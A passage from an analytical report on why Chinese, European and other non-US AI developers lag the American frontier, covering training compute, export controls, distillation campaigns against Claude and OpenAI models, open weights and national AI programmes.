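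Anthropic's figures fit this account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, and Epoch AI's estimates of their compute differ by only about a fifth, but the later model scored 10.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The score rose by another 39 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2. Even if Fable 5.2 took ten times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the extra compute would account for only about 9 of those points, based on the Llama figures. This calculation is rough because it applies a slope from Meta's models to Anthropic's index.

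Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, which seems to contradict Kaplan. But their data are older and leave out reasoning models, so both findings could be right for the periods they cover. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, which lies in between, is that better methods provide slightly more than half of the frontier's yearly gain.

Anthropic has a policy interest in disclosing that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Several American laws use that figure as the threshold for regulating a model, and the company wants to lower it to 10²⁵. But the disclosure also lets competitors learn how little compute a frontier model needs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged this drawback. He also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though it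 can't see their data.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suggests that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. He uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5. This is a guess, and he had just cut his estimate for the Opus 4 models to about a quarter of its previous value because of the disclosure.

Kimi K3's size, about 104 billion active parameters, allows a rough estimate of its training compute. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as K2, pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and with twice as much text it took 2 × 10²⁵. On Nesov's figure, Fable 5 would then have used between 15 and 30 times as much compute. With equal methods, that difference would put K3 about 11 to 14 ECI points behind, but the actual gap was 5. Compute is therefore more than enough to explain why K3 trailed Fable 5. Distillation,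 K3's slightly later release and errors in the guesses may explain why the gap wasn't larger.

If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, several Chinese companies could probably find the chips for one run. On Kaplan's account, they still wouldn't know how to use those chips as well as Anthropic does, because Anthropic learned this partly from experiments that they don't have the compute to run. Compute would still explain the gap, but indirectly, and a follower could make up some of the difference whenever a method leaks or appears in a paper.

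The leading labs' research compute may also be giving them a lead the public can't see. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, a larger gain than the 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

### Export controls as a changing experiment

An ideal experiment would cut one group's chips and leave everything else alone. American policy has changed China's supply several times, but never in isolation:

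- In October 2022 the United States first restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for Chinese customers.
- Nvidia sold none of those weaker chips, the H20, in China in its second fiscal quarter of 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.
- In November 2025 the Trump administration refused to allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A month later it decided to allow the older H200, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) records.
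- At about the same time, American authorities cracked down on smuggling, and more Chinese developers turned to renting chips abroad. This comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter summary of reports by The Information and The New York Times.
- In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its Ascend chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported.
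- On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China. Beijing had already been blocking imports of its chips.
- On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires licences for data centres in five other countries if they host advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing sites have 90 days to get one.

The last rule matters a great deal for interpreting Kimi K3. Parekh reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these chips played a vital role in training K3. The model is therefore good evidence that a Chinese team can scale up successfully, but much weaker evidence that it could do so with Chinese chips.

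Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the November rental price and the same 40% efficiency as before, that money would have bought about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, several times the estimate for K3's pretraining. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. The forecast is specific, but it comes from unnamed people, and Moonshot has some reason to make the rule look harmful.

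Huawei is unlikely to make up the shortfall soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Huawei's output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's. Imports could have made a much bigger difference. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

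Training on Chinese chips is possible but harder. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese hardware can handle a large pretraining run, and the main problem is the number of chips available.

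The new rule's effect will be harder to isolate because American companies started to block distillation more aggressively two months earlier. Z.ai's next flagship is late, and the reported causes include both the rule and the blocking. A slowdown in 2027 could therefore come from fewer chips, less access to American models' outputs, or both.

### What 2027 could show

As a rough prediction from the lag formula, if the rule cut a Chinese developer's effective compute to half of what it would otherwise have been, the developer's lag would grow by about three months. A cut to a third would add a little over four months. The effect would take time to appear because existing data centres have until about mid-February 2027 to get licences. Much of the training for models released that spring will happen before then, so models released in the second half of the year will be a better test.

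The compute explanation would gain support if the lag on private tests grew by roughly that much, and grew most for companies that had relied on rented chips, like Moonshot. The losses of Chinese base models should also fall more slowly, which would help distinguish a lack of compute from the blocking of distillation, since the latter mainly affects post-training. A recovery after a developer regained access to chips would be stronger evidence, because it is hard to see what else would cause it.

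If the lag is still four to seven months at the end of 2027, that would count against the compute explanation, provided that Chinese developers had actually lost access to the chips. If they had found other ways to rent them, the lag would be little evidence either way. Stronger evidence against the explanation would be a Chinese developer that obtained as much compute as Anthropic, for research as well as training, and still trailed by as much a year or two later. xAI already provides weaker evidence of this kind. It has had far more chips than Moonshot is likely to have had, but in September 2026 its best model scored about a point lower than Moonshot's.

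## Distillation and access to model weights

Some of the gains in Chinese models come from copying American ones, which makes the Chinese models weaker evidence that scaling works everywhere. Copying has probably saved Chinese developers months of work, mostly in post-training, but it can't replace the pretraining of a model as large as Kimi K3. Developers also still have to do most of their reinforcement learning with their own models and chips.

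### How distillation works

Distillation once meant only training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to every possible answer, as Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues did in 2015. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all those probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so a competitor has to work with the finished text. It sends the closed model many prompts, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to predict the good ones token by token. The most useful answers include the reasoning that led to them, which is why American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning.

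A teacher model can also help less directly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from training data or to grade a student model's work during reinforcement learning. Grading is especially useful for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as translating a large program into another language.

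Distillation takes much less compute than finding the same behaviour by reinforcement learning because it skips most of the failed attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries, and each try takes 10,000 tokens. It would have to generate about ten million tokens to get one success. A teacher that solves the problem half the time needs only about 20,000. The teacher's solution also gives the student a target for every token, rather than a single reward for the whole attempt.

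DeepSeek tried both reinforcement learning and distillation on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% when trained instead on solutions written by R1. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), whereas Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on almost 4,000 times as many.

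### How much a student gains

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the gain from distillation by training Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, either on worked solutions from an American frontier developer's model or, as a control, on questions with only the final answers. Before this training, the model scored 0.8% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on final answers raised the score to 3.4%, and training on worked solutions raised it to between 52% and 55%, depending on which model wrote them. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the model scored 11.3% after training on final answers and 12% to 16% after training on worked solutions.

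The arithmetic result probably overstates how much the student learned. A score below 1% suggests that the original model mostly failed to put its answers in the expected format, which a few examples can fix. The small gain on MATH is a better guide to how much a weak student can learn.

Larger models learn more from distillation. Epoch AI used GPQA, the set of difficult science questions that CAISI also used, to compare R1 with the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

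| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

All four students had the same teacher, so the differences between them come mainly from their size and pretraining. A developer that distills another model therefore still gains from scaling up. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA. This uneven transfer may partly explain cases where a distilled model does much better on a well-known mathematics test than on other tests.

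None of these students outperformed R1, their teacher. Whether a student can outperform its teacher depends partly on the student's capacity. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula in which the student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a gap that shrinks to zero as the student's size and training data grow without limit. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, but one that is too far ahead makes the student worse.

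*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested a different kind of teacher, a small model inside a program that called it several times for each problem. A student with 1.7 billion parameters still performed worse than this teacher when the researchers tried other mixtures of data, trained it for longer or adjusted more of its weights. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher.

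*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found the capacity problem in only some tasks and settings. Most students improved, but on tasks where distillation worked badly, a stronger teacher didn't reliably produce a better student.

Commercial models have also outperformed their teachers. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who writes Interconnects, points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to internal distillation from Opus. A developer can also continue with reinforcement learning after the student has learned what it can from the teacher. So a distilled Chinese model could in principle overtake the American model it learned from, though imitation alone would rarely be enough.

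### What American companies have reported

Anthropic published its first detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within a day.

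The later figures are much larger. In June, Anthropic told American senators and officials that operators linked to Alibaba had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added. In the September report, which covers seven Chinese developers, Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Anthropic also tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot.

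OpenAI has released less information. In February it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, beginning in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so anything it obtained through the campaign would have come too late to affect most of K3's training.

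Outsiders can't check OpenAI's or Anthropic's logs. Both compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for export controls, which it says distillation undermines. But its evidence seems stronger than OpenAI's, because it says it matched some traffic to individual researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. Both can count only the distillation they detect, so the true totals could be higher.

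The number of exchanges is a poor indicator of how much a model improved. Lambert estimated that the exchanges in the February report came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, which is enough to improve post-training meaningfully. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long, its 151 million would amount to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. But Moonshot's total was less than a sixth of Alibaba's, and K3 scored slightly higher on the ECI than Qwen 3.8 Max. Qwen 3.8 Max, released just after the period Anthropic counted, improved on its predecessor at about the American frontier's usual pace, so Alibaba's campaign, the largest known, had led to no obvious jump by August.

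### The Reuters review and the Chinese replies

Some of the best evidence of copying comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries its findings. They show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use:

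- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

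These authors openly named their teacher models, so the evidence is hard to dispute. But the projects are small, and two of them involve models well below the frontier. They show that the practice is common in China, but they don't show that it produced Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found similar uses in military research, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

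The Chinese companies have said little. Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters about the documents, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to its later report on distillation. In September, Washington accused six companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation, and the main public reply came from the Chinese government. China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry also called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that American companies distill Chinese models too.

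Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. An American official told Reuters that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

### How much of the progress is copied

American officials and some AI researchers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. The official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

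In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues that the effect of distillation is overstated because copied answers mostly give a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. During reinforcement learning the model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers can interfere. DeepSeek had already shown with R1-Zero that a developer can skip the copied examples, though training is less efficient without them. Beren also thinks Chinese companies could pay human experts to write examples, as American ones do, and copy mainly because it is cheaper. Zyphra uses distillation itself, so he has practical experience but also some reason to defend the practice.

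Lambert broadly agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He expects copying to help most when a developer enters a field where it has little data, such as research physics. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to influence Kimi K3. Older Claude models are more plausible teachers for K3. K3 scored within half a point of Claude Opus 4.8 on the ECI and beat it on most of the benchmarks Moonshot published. If K3 learned mainly from Opus models, it caught up with them in general ability, which probably took more than imitation.

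CNAS makes the opposite case, arguing that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't invest so much in distillation if it weren't worthwhile. It also notes that China has fewer firms selling expert-written training data, which may leave its developers more dependent on American models. The first argument shows that distillation is worth the money, but distillation is inexpensive, so the benefit needn't be huge.

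CNAS accepts that nobody can directly measure how much distillation helps Chinese models, because that would require training a frontier model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models do better in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because those skills are easier to copy or because Chinese companies care more about them.

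Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. With twentyfold yearly growth, the lag formula equates a threefold saving to about four months of lag and a fivefold saving to about six. Moonshot's apparent threefold efficiency advantage over OpenAI falls within Epoch's range, so distillation could account for all of it.

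These estimates also complicate the case that chips explain the gap. With a fivefold deficit in compute, the expected lag is about six months without any distillation. Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With a tenfold deficit, the expected lag is nine months, which a threefold saving from distillation would cut to about five. Both six and five months fall within the measured lag of four to seven months, so the measured lag doesn't show how much distillation has shortened it.

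The gains are still evidence of scaling, though weaker evidence. Moonshot had to pretrain K3 itself, and larger student models learn more from the same teacher model. Copying mainly makes it hard to tell whether Moonshot could have found the post-training methods and examples on its own, and how long that would have taken.

### Tighter safeguards as a test

American companies made their models harder to copy in the second half of 2026, which created a rough test of how much Chinese progress depended on copying. Progress should nearly stop if it depended mainly on copying, but slow and then continue if copying was only a shortcut.

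Early signs suggest a slowdown. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. One person familiar with the project told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule on overseas data centres could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, a reworked version of an older 750-billion-parameter model. The company claims that GLM-5.4's new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

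This evidence is weak. It comes from one anonymous person, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause. GLM-5.5 is also four times as large as the model behind GLM-5.4, and an increase that large might well have caused a delay of a month or two anyway. GLM-5.4 may be evidence against the idea that Z.ai depends on copying, if independent tests confirm the company's claim and the gain came from the new design.

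Moonshot's response makes the test harder to interpret, because the company lost access to only some of the models it could distill. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. In Epoch AI's September data, neither Google nor Meta had a model that scored higher than K3. Moonshot may have wanted particular skills, or found their newer releases more useful.

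Moonshot also released K3.1 Pro, a substantial improvement on K3, in October, after OpenAI had begun to disrupt the July campaign. Moonshot may have collected the data it needed earlier, so the release doesn't show that it can now do without distilling American models. Models that start post-training in 2027 will be better evidence, especially if Google and Meta also tighten their safeguards.

### What weights provide

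Other developers can run an open-weight model without the original company's permission, fine-tune it and study how it works inside. They can also read its full output probabilities, which lets them use distillation in the original sense. This isn't possible with a closed model.

The weight files don't contain the training data, the reinforcement-learning tasks or the results of failed experiments. Someone who has the weights therefore can't repeat the training run and knows only part of what the model's developer would do next, but they don't have to pay for pretraining. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro mostly by giving K3 more post-training. Another company with K3's weights could have tried the same, but it would have needed its own tasks, software and a large number of chips.

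Even running a large model takes a lot of hardware. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision, or two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 70 of them would hold the weights but leave no room for users' text. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so 20 would be enough. Renting 20 B300s at the November price costs about $1.3 million a year. Storing the weights at lower precision would reduce this cost, usually with some loss of quality.

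A university or medium-sized company could afford that, but its one copy of the model could serve only a limited number of people at a time. Training takes far more computation. Repeating K3's pretraining on the same 20 chips would take about 16 years, even on the lower estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP. Publishing weights therefore lets many more people use a model, but only organizations with enough chips to train its successor can build one.

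### Models built on other countries' weights

Developers in China and the United States build on each other's open models. DeepSeek trained versions of Meta's Llama on R1's outputs in January 2025. A month later the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 fine-tuned to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship.

Chinese models have since become the more common starting point. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Most adaptations are small projects, so the figure reflects popularity more than capability. Sequoia is also an investor rather than a research group.

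The same article describes a more ambitious case, in which the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently but used text written by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training. This supports the Chinese ministry's point that distillation runs in both directions. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's outputs, some of what Inkling learned may have come indirectly from Anthropic.

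Derived models can easily distort a count of the countries that can build advanced AI. When a developer in one country fine-tunes a model from another, a strong result is mainly evidence about the original developer's pretraining. It also shows what the second developer can do in post-training, but only when compared with the model it started from.

### Theft of weights

No foreign developer is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. The known leaks are less serious, and neither involved the best model of its time. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama models online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers, and in January 2024 a Mistral model leaked through a customer with early access. American prosecutors have also charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI secrets, but the files he allegedly took described chips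 and data-centre software. Such know-how could be more useful than a finished set of weights to a company trying to build its own next model.

A successful theft might stay secret, particularly if a government carried it out, so the lack of confirmed cases proves little. The public models are slightly better evidence. A Chinese company that had Claude Mythos Preview's weights could have copied its hacking ability into its own models, yet Kimi K3 fell far short of the best American models in the British and American hacking tests. CNAS suggests that theft may be less tempting than it sounds, partly because distillation extracts some of the same abilities without stealing the weights.

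## Developers outside the United States and China

France's Mistral is the strongest AI developer outside the United States and China, but its best model is still roughly ten or eleven months behind the American frontier. Developers in South Korea, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, India and Canada are probably further behind. Export controls can't be the main reason, since all six countries can mostly buy Nvidia's chips, though the Emirates needs American licences. Developers in these countries have spent far less on computing power than the American leaders, and several aren't trying to build the world's most capable model. Neither fact fully explains why Mistral also trails the Chinese developer Moonshot.

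### The strongest models

Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and the finished weights three weeks later. Artificial Analysis scored the preview at 38 on its main index, the Intelligence Index. That made it the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). Open models from four Chinese developers (Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek) scored higher.

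Later that month the firm introduced a harder version of the index, which puts 60% of the weight on private test sets or held-out answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 57 for GPT-6 Astra and 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 32. The finished Large 4 scored 26 on a slightly revised version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*.

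| Country | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Trained from | Score | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | 1 trillion (49 billion active) | 0.5–2 × 10²⁵ | scratch | 26 (Intelligence Index) | 10–11 months |
| France | Mistral Medium 3.5, April 2026 | 128 billion | — | — | 142.5 (ECI) | 16 months |
| France | Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | — | — | — | 134.9 (ECI) | 8 months |
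| South Korea | K-EXAONE (LG), January 2026 | 236 billion (23 billion active) | — | scratch | below Large 4 | longer than Large 4's |
| Japan | PLaMo (Preferred Networks) | — | — | scratch | below Large 4 | longer than Large 4's |
| UAE | Falcon family | — | — | scratch | below Large 4 | longer than Large 4's |
| UAE | Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | scratch | 111.3 (ECI) | 18 months |
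| India | Sarvam 105B, February 2026 | 105 billion | — | scratch | below Large 4 | longer than Large 4's |
| Canada | Command A+ (Cohere) | — | — | — | below Large 4 | longer than Large 4's |

A dash means that the value is unknown. The entries "below Large 4" follow from Artificial Analysis's ranking, on the assumption that the firm had tested each country's best model. Only the French figures are good enough to support conclusions about how well scaling works.

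Even the lag for Large 4 is a rough estimate, because the model has no known ECI score. The estimate assumes that Large 4 is about as capable overall as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored close to two American models from November and December 2025. In a blind test that Mistral ran with Surge AI, annotators rated Large 4's code above GLM-5.2's, but Large 4 trails the newer GLM-5.3 on the broader Intelligence Index. These results make the assumption plausible, but the estimate could easily be off by a few months in either direction.

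The estimate of Large 4's training compute comes from the hardware. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it used them for about two months. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s and achieved 40% of its peak speed, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is probably too high, since it would be enough to train Large 4 on 68 trillion tokens, more than four times as much text as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Training Large 4 on as much text as K2 would have needed about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

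### Training from scratch and building on other models

South Korea's government chose to fund national AI models built from scratch rather than adapt models that others had already pretrained. In August 2025 it picked five teams: Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. It dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud in the January 2026 round. Naver had used a ready-made image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen, which the government judged incompatible with the programme's rules. LG's K-EXAONE came first in that round.

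Naver announced a Korean model larger than GPT-3 a year after OpenAI described GPT-3, so South Korea was once among the fastest countries to follow OpenAI. Axios describes Naver's current model, HyperCLOVA X, as optimized for the Korean market and adaptable to a customer's own data.

Japanese developers differ in how much they rely on foreign models. Preferred Networks trains its PLaMo models from scratch and sells specialized versions to banks, hospitals and manufacturers. Rakuten built an early model on the weights of Mistral 7B. Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra depends on American models, which it coordinates and treats as interchangeable. Sakana claims that the combined system can match Claude Mythos Preview. If so, that shows Sakana is good at coordinating models, but not that a Japanese developer could train one as capable.

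India has moved from adapting existing models to pretraining its own. In May 2025, Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, released Sarvam-M, which it built on a small Mistral model. In February 2026, it presented a 105-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch.

According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, national AI projects still depended heavily on a few open-weight suppliers at the end of 2025, and used Meta's Llama more than any other base model. Meta then kept the weights of Muse Spark private, and Alibaba signalled that it might do the same with Qwen. Fewer open models would push more countries to do their own pretraining, the harder and more expensive part of building a model. Meta has since released an open version of Muse Spark, so that pressure may have eased.

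Some of the models that Epoch AI lists under one country are derived from models built in another. For example, Stable Beluga 2 (2023), from the London company Stability AI, is listed under the United Kingdom with a score of 116.6. Stability AI made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2-70B, which scores 113.6, so at most three points of Stable Beluga 2's score come from British work.

### How Mistral fell behind

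Mistral wasn't always so far behind. It matched the original GPT-4 in July 2024, the same week as Meta. In May 2025, its Medium 3 model scored about 135 on the ECI, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 147. OpenAI's first reasoning models had reached Medium 3's level in September 2024, so Mistral's lag was eight months, not much longer than the average Chinese lag.

A year later, Mistral's lag was far longer. When it released Medium 3.5 in April 2026, the model was 19 points and 16 months behind the American frontier. The 2025 lag is uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Medium 3 runs from about 126 to 136. At the bottom of that range, Medium 3 was only about as good as the original GPT-4, which was by then more than two years old. The lag may therefore already have been long in 2025, but nothing suggests that it shrank before Large 4.

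The decline coincided with a sharp rise in spending by the leading American labs. IntuitionLabs, a software company's website, reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 of Nvidia's newest GPUs near Paris, and made a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden. These sums are large for a European start-up, but Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, or $830 million about every eight days.

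The difference in chips is similar. The 13,800 GPUs are equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s, while Anthropic already had access to at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For a deficit of about thirtyfold, with effective compute growing twentyfold a year, the lag formula gives a lag of 14 months. The cluster that trained Large 4 was smaller, equivalent to about 9,500 H100s. If that were all the compute Mistral had, the deficit would be about a hundredfold and the expected lag 18 months.

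Mistral's actual lag of 10 to 16 months is within or below that range, so a shortage of computing power could explain all of it. Mistral had this shortage because it lacked the money to buy more chips, not because of export rules.

France, Japan and the Emirates are all richer per person than China, so national wealth doesn't explain why frontier models are concentrated in the United States and China. A frontier model requires one organization to spend billions of dollars a year on a product that may not pay for itself. American companies can raise that much from investors or take it from profitable businesses such as Google's advertising. Governments have so far mostly offered much smaller sums, and South Korea initially split its programme among five teams.

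### When more compute brought a clear gain

Mistral's Large 4 is the best evidence that scaling works in Europe. Mistral trained its predecessor, Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs, which are about as fast as H100s for training. Large 4's cluster therefore had about three times the computing power, though the difference in total training compute also depends on how long Mistral trained Large 3.

Mistral's Large 3 scored 23 on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, according to an Artificial Analysis post from early 2026 that OKX reproduced. The preview of Large 4 scored 38 in October, but Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between, so the 15-point gain is approximate. The improvement is also large on the newest version, where Large 4 scores 26 and Medium 3.5, Mistral's flagship half a year earlier, scores 5.

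Methods everywhere improved during those months, so extra compute was not the only cause. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between Medium 3.5 and Large 4 either. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* explains that Medium 3.5 is a "dense" model, which means it uses all 128 billion parameters for every token. Large 4 gets much better results with less computation per token, using only 49 billion parameters.

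In the last three weeks of training, after the preview, Mistral continued to scale up reinforcement learning, with more mixed results. Mistral reports that this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the public test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%, with "no signs of saturation". Over the same period, the model's score on the Intelligence Index rose only from 25 to 26.

The extra training cut the average time per task on the index from 40 minutes for the preview to 20 for the finished model, and the average cost from $4.21 to $2.06. Mistral had trained the model mainly for coding and cyber defence, so a small change in general ability isn't surprising.

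### When more compute brought no gain

Falcon-180B was one of the largest open models when the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released it in September 2023. Training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 4.5 times as much as Meta had used for Llama 2-70B, released seven weeks earlier.

If Falcon-180B had followed the trend of the Llama models, it would have scored about 6 ECI points higher than Llama 2-70B. It scored 2.3 points lower. The uncertainty ranges are very wide for models this old, so the two may have been equally good, but the scores show no sign of the expected gain.

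The institute trained Falcon-180B on about 19 tokens per parameter, almost the same ratio as Chinchilla, so the model didn't have the shortage of training data that Hoffmann and colleagues found in earlier models. A more likely cause of its mediocre performance is the content of the data, most of which came from filtered web pages. Post-training may also have contributed. The case shows that a wealthy state can buy the compute and still get a mediocre model. This is consistent with the scaling laws, which assume that data and methods stay the same.

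The Emirati laboratory later turned to smaller models. Its Falcon 2 model of May 2024 had 11 billion parameters and scored 108.0, just over three points below Falcon-180B. Axios reports that the current Falcon models focus on reasoning and on running on smaller devices.

Mistral's Small 4 model has 6.5 billion active parameters, less than a sixth as many as Large 3, but it scored 27 on the version of the index where Large 3 scored 23. Artificial Analysis tested Small 4 in its reasoning mode, which probably explains the higher score. By 2026, a large pretraining run without strong reasoning training afterwards was a poor use of compute.

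### Staff, data and goals

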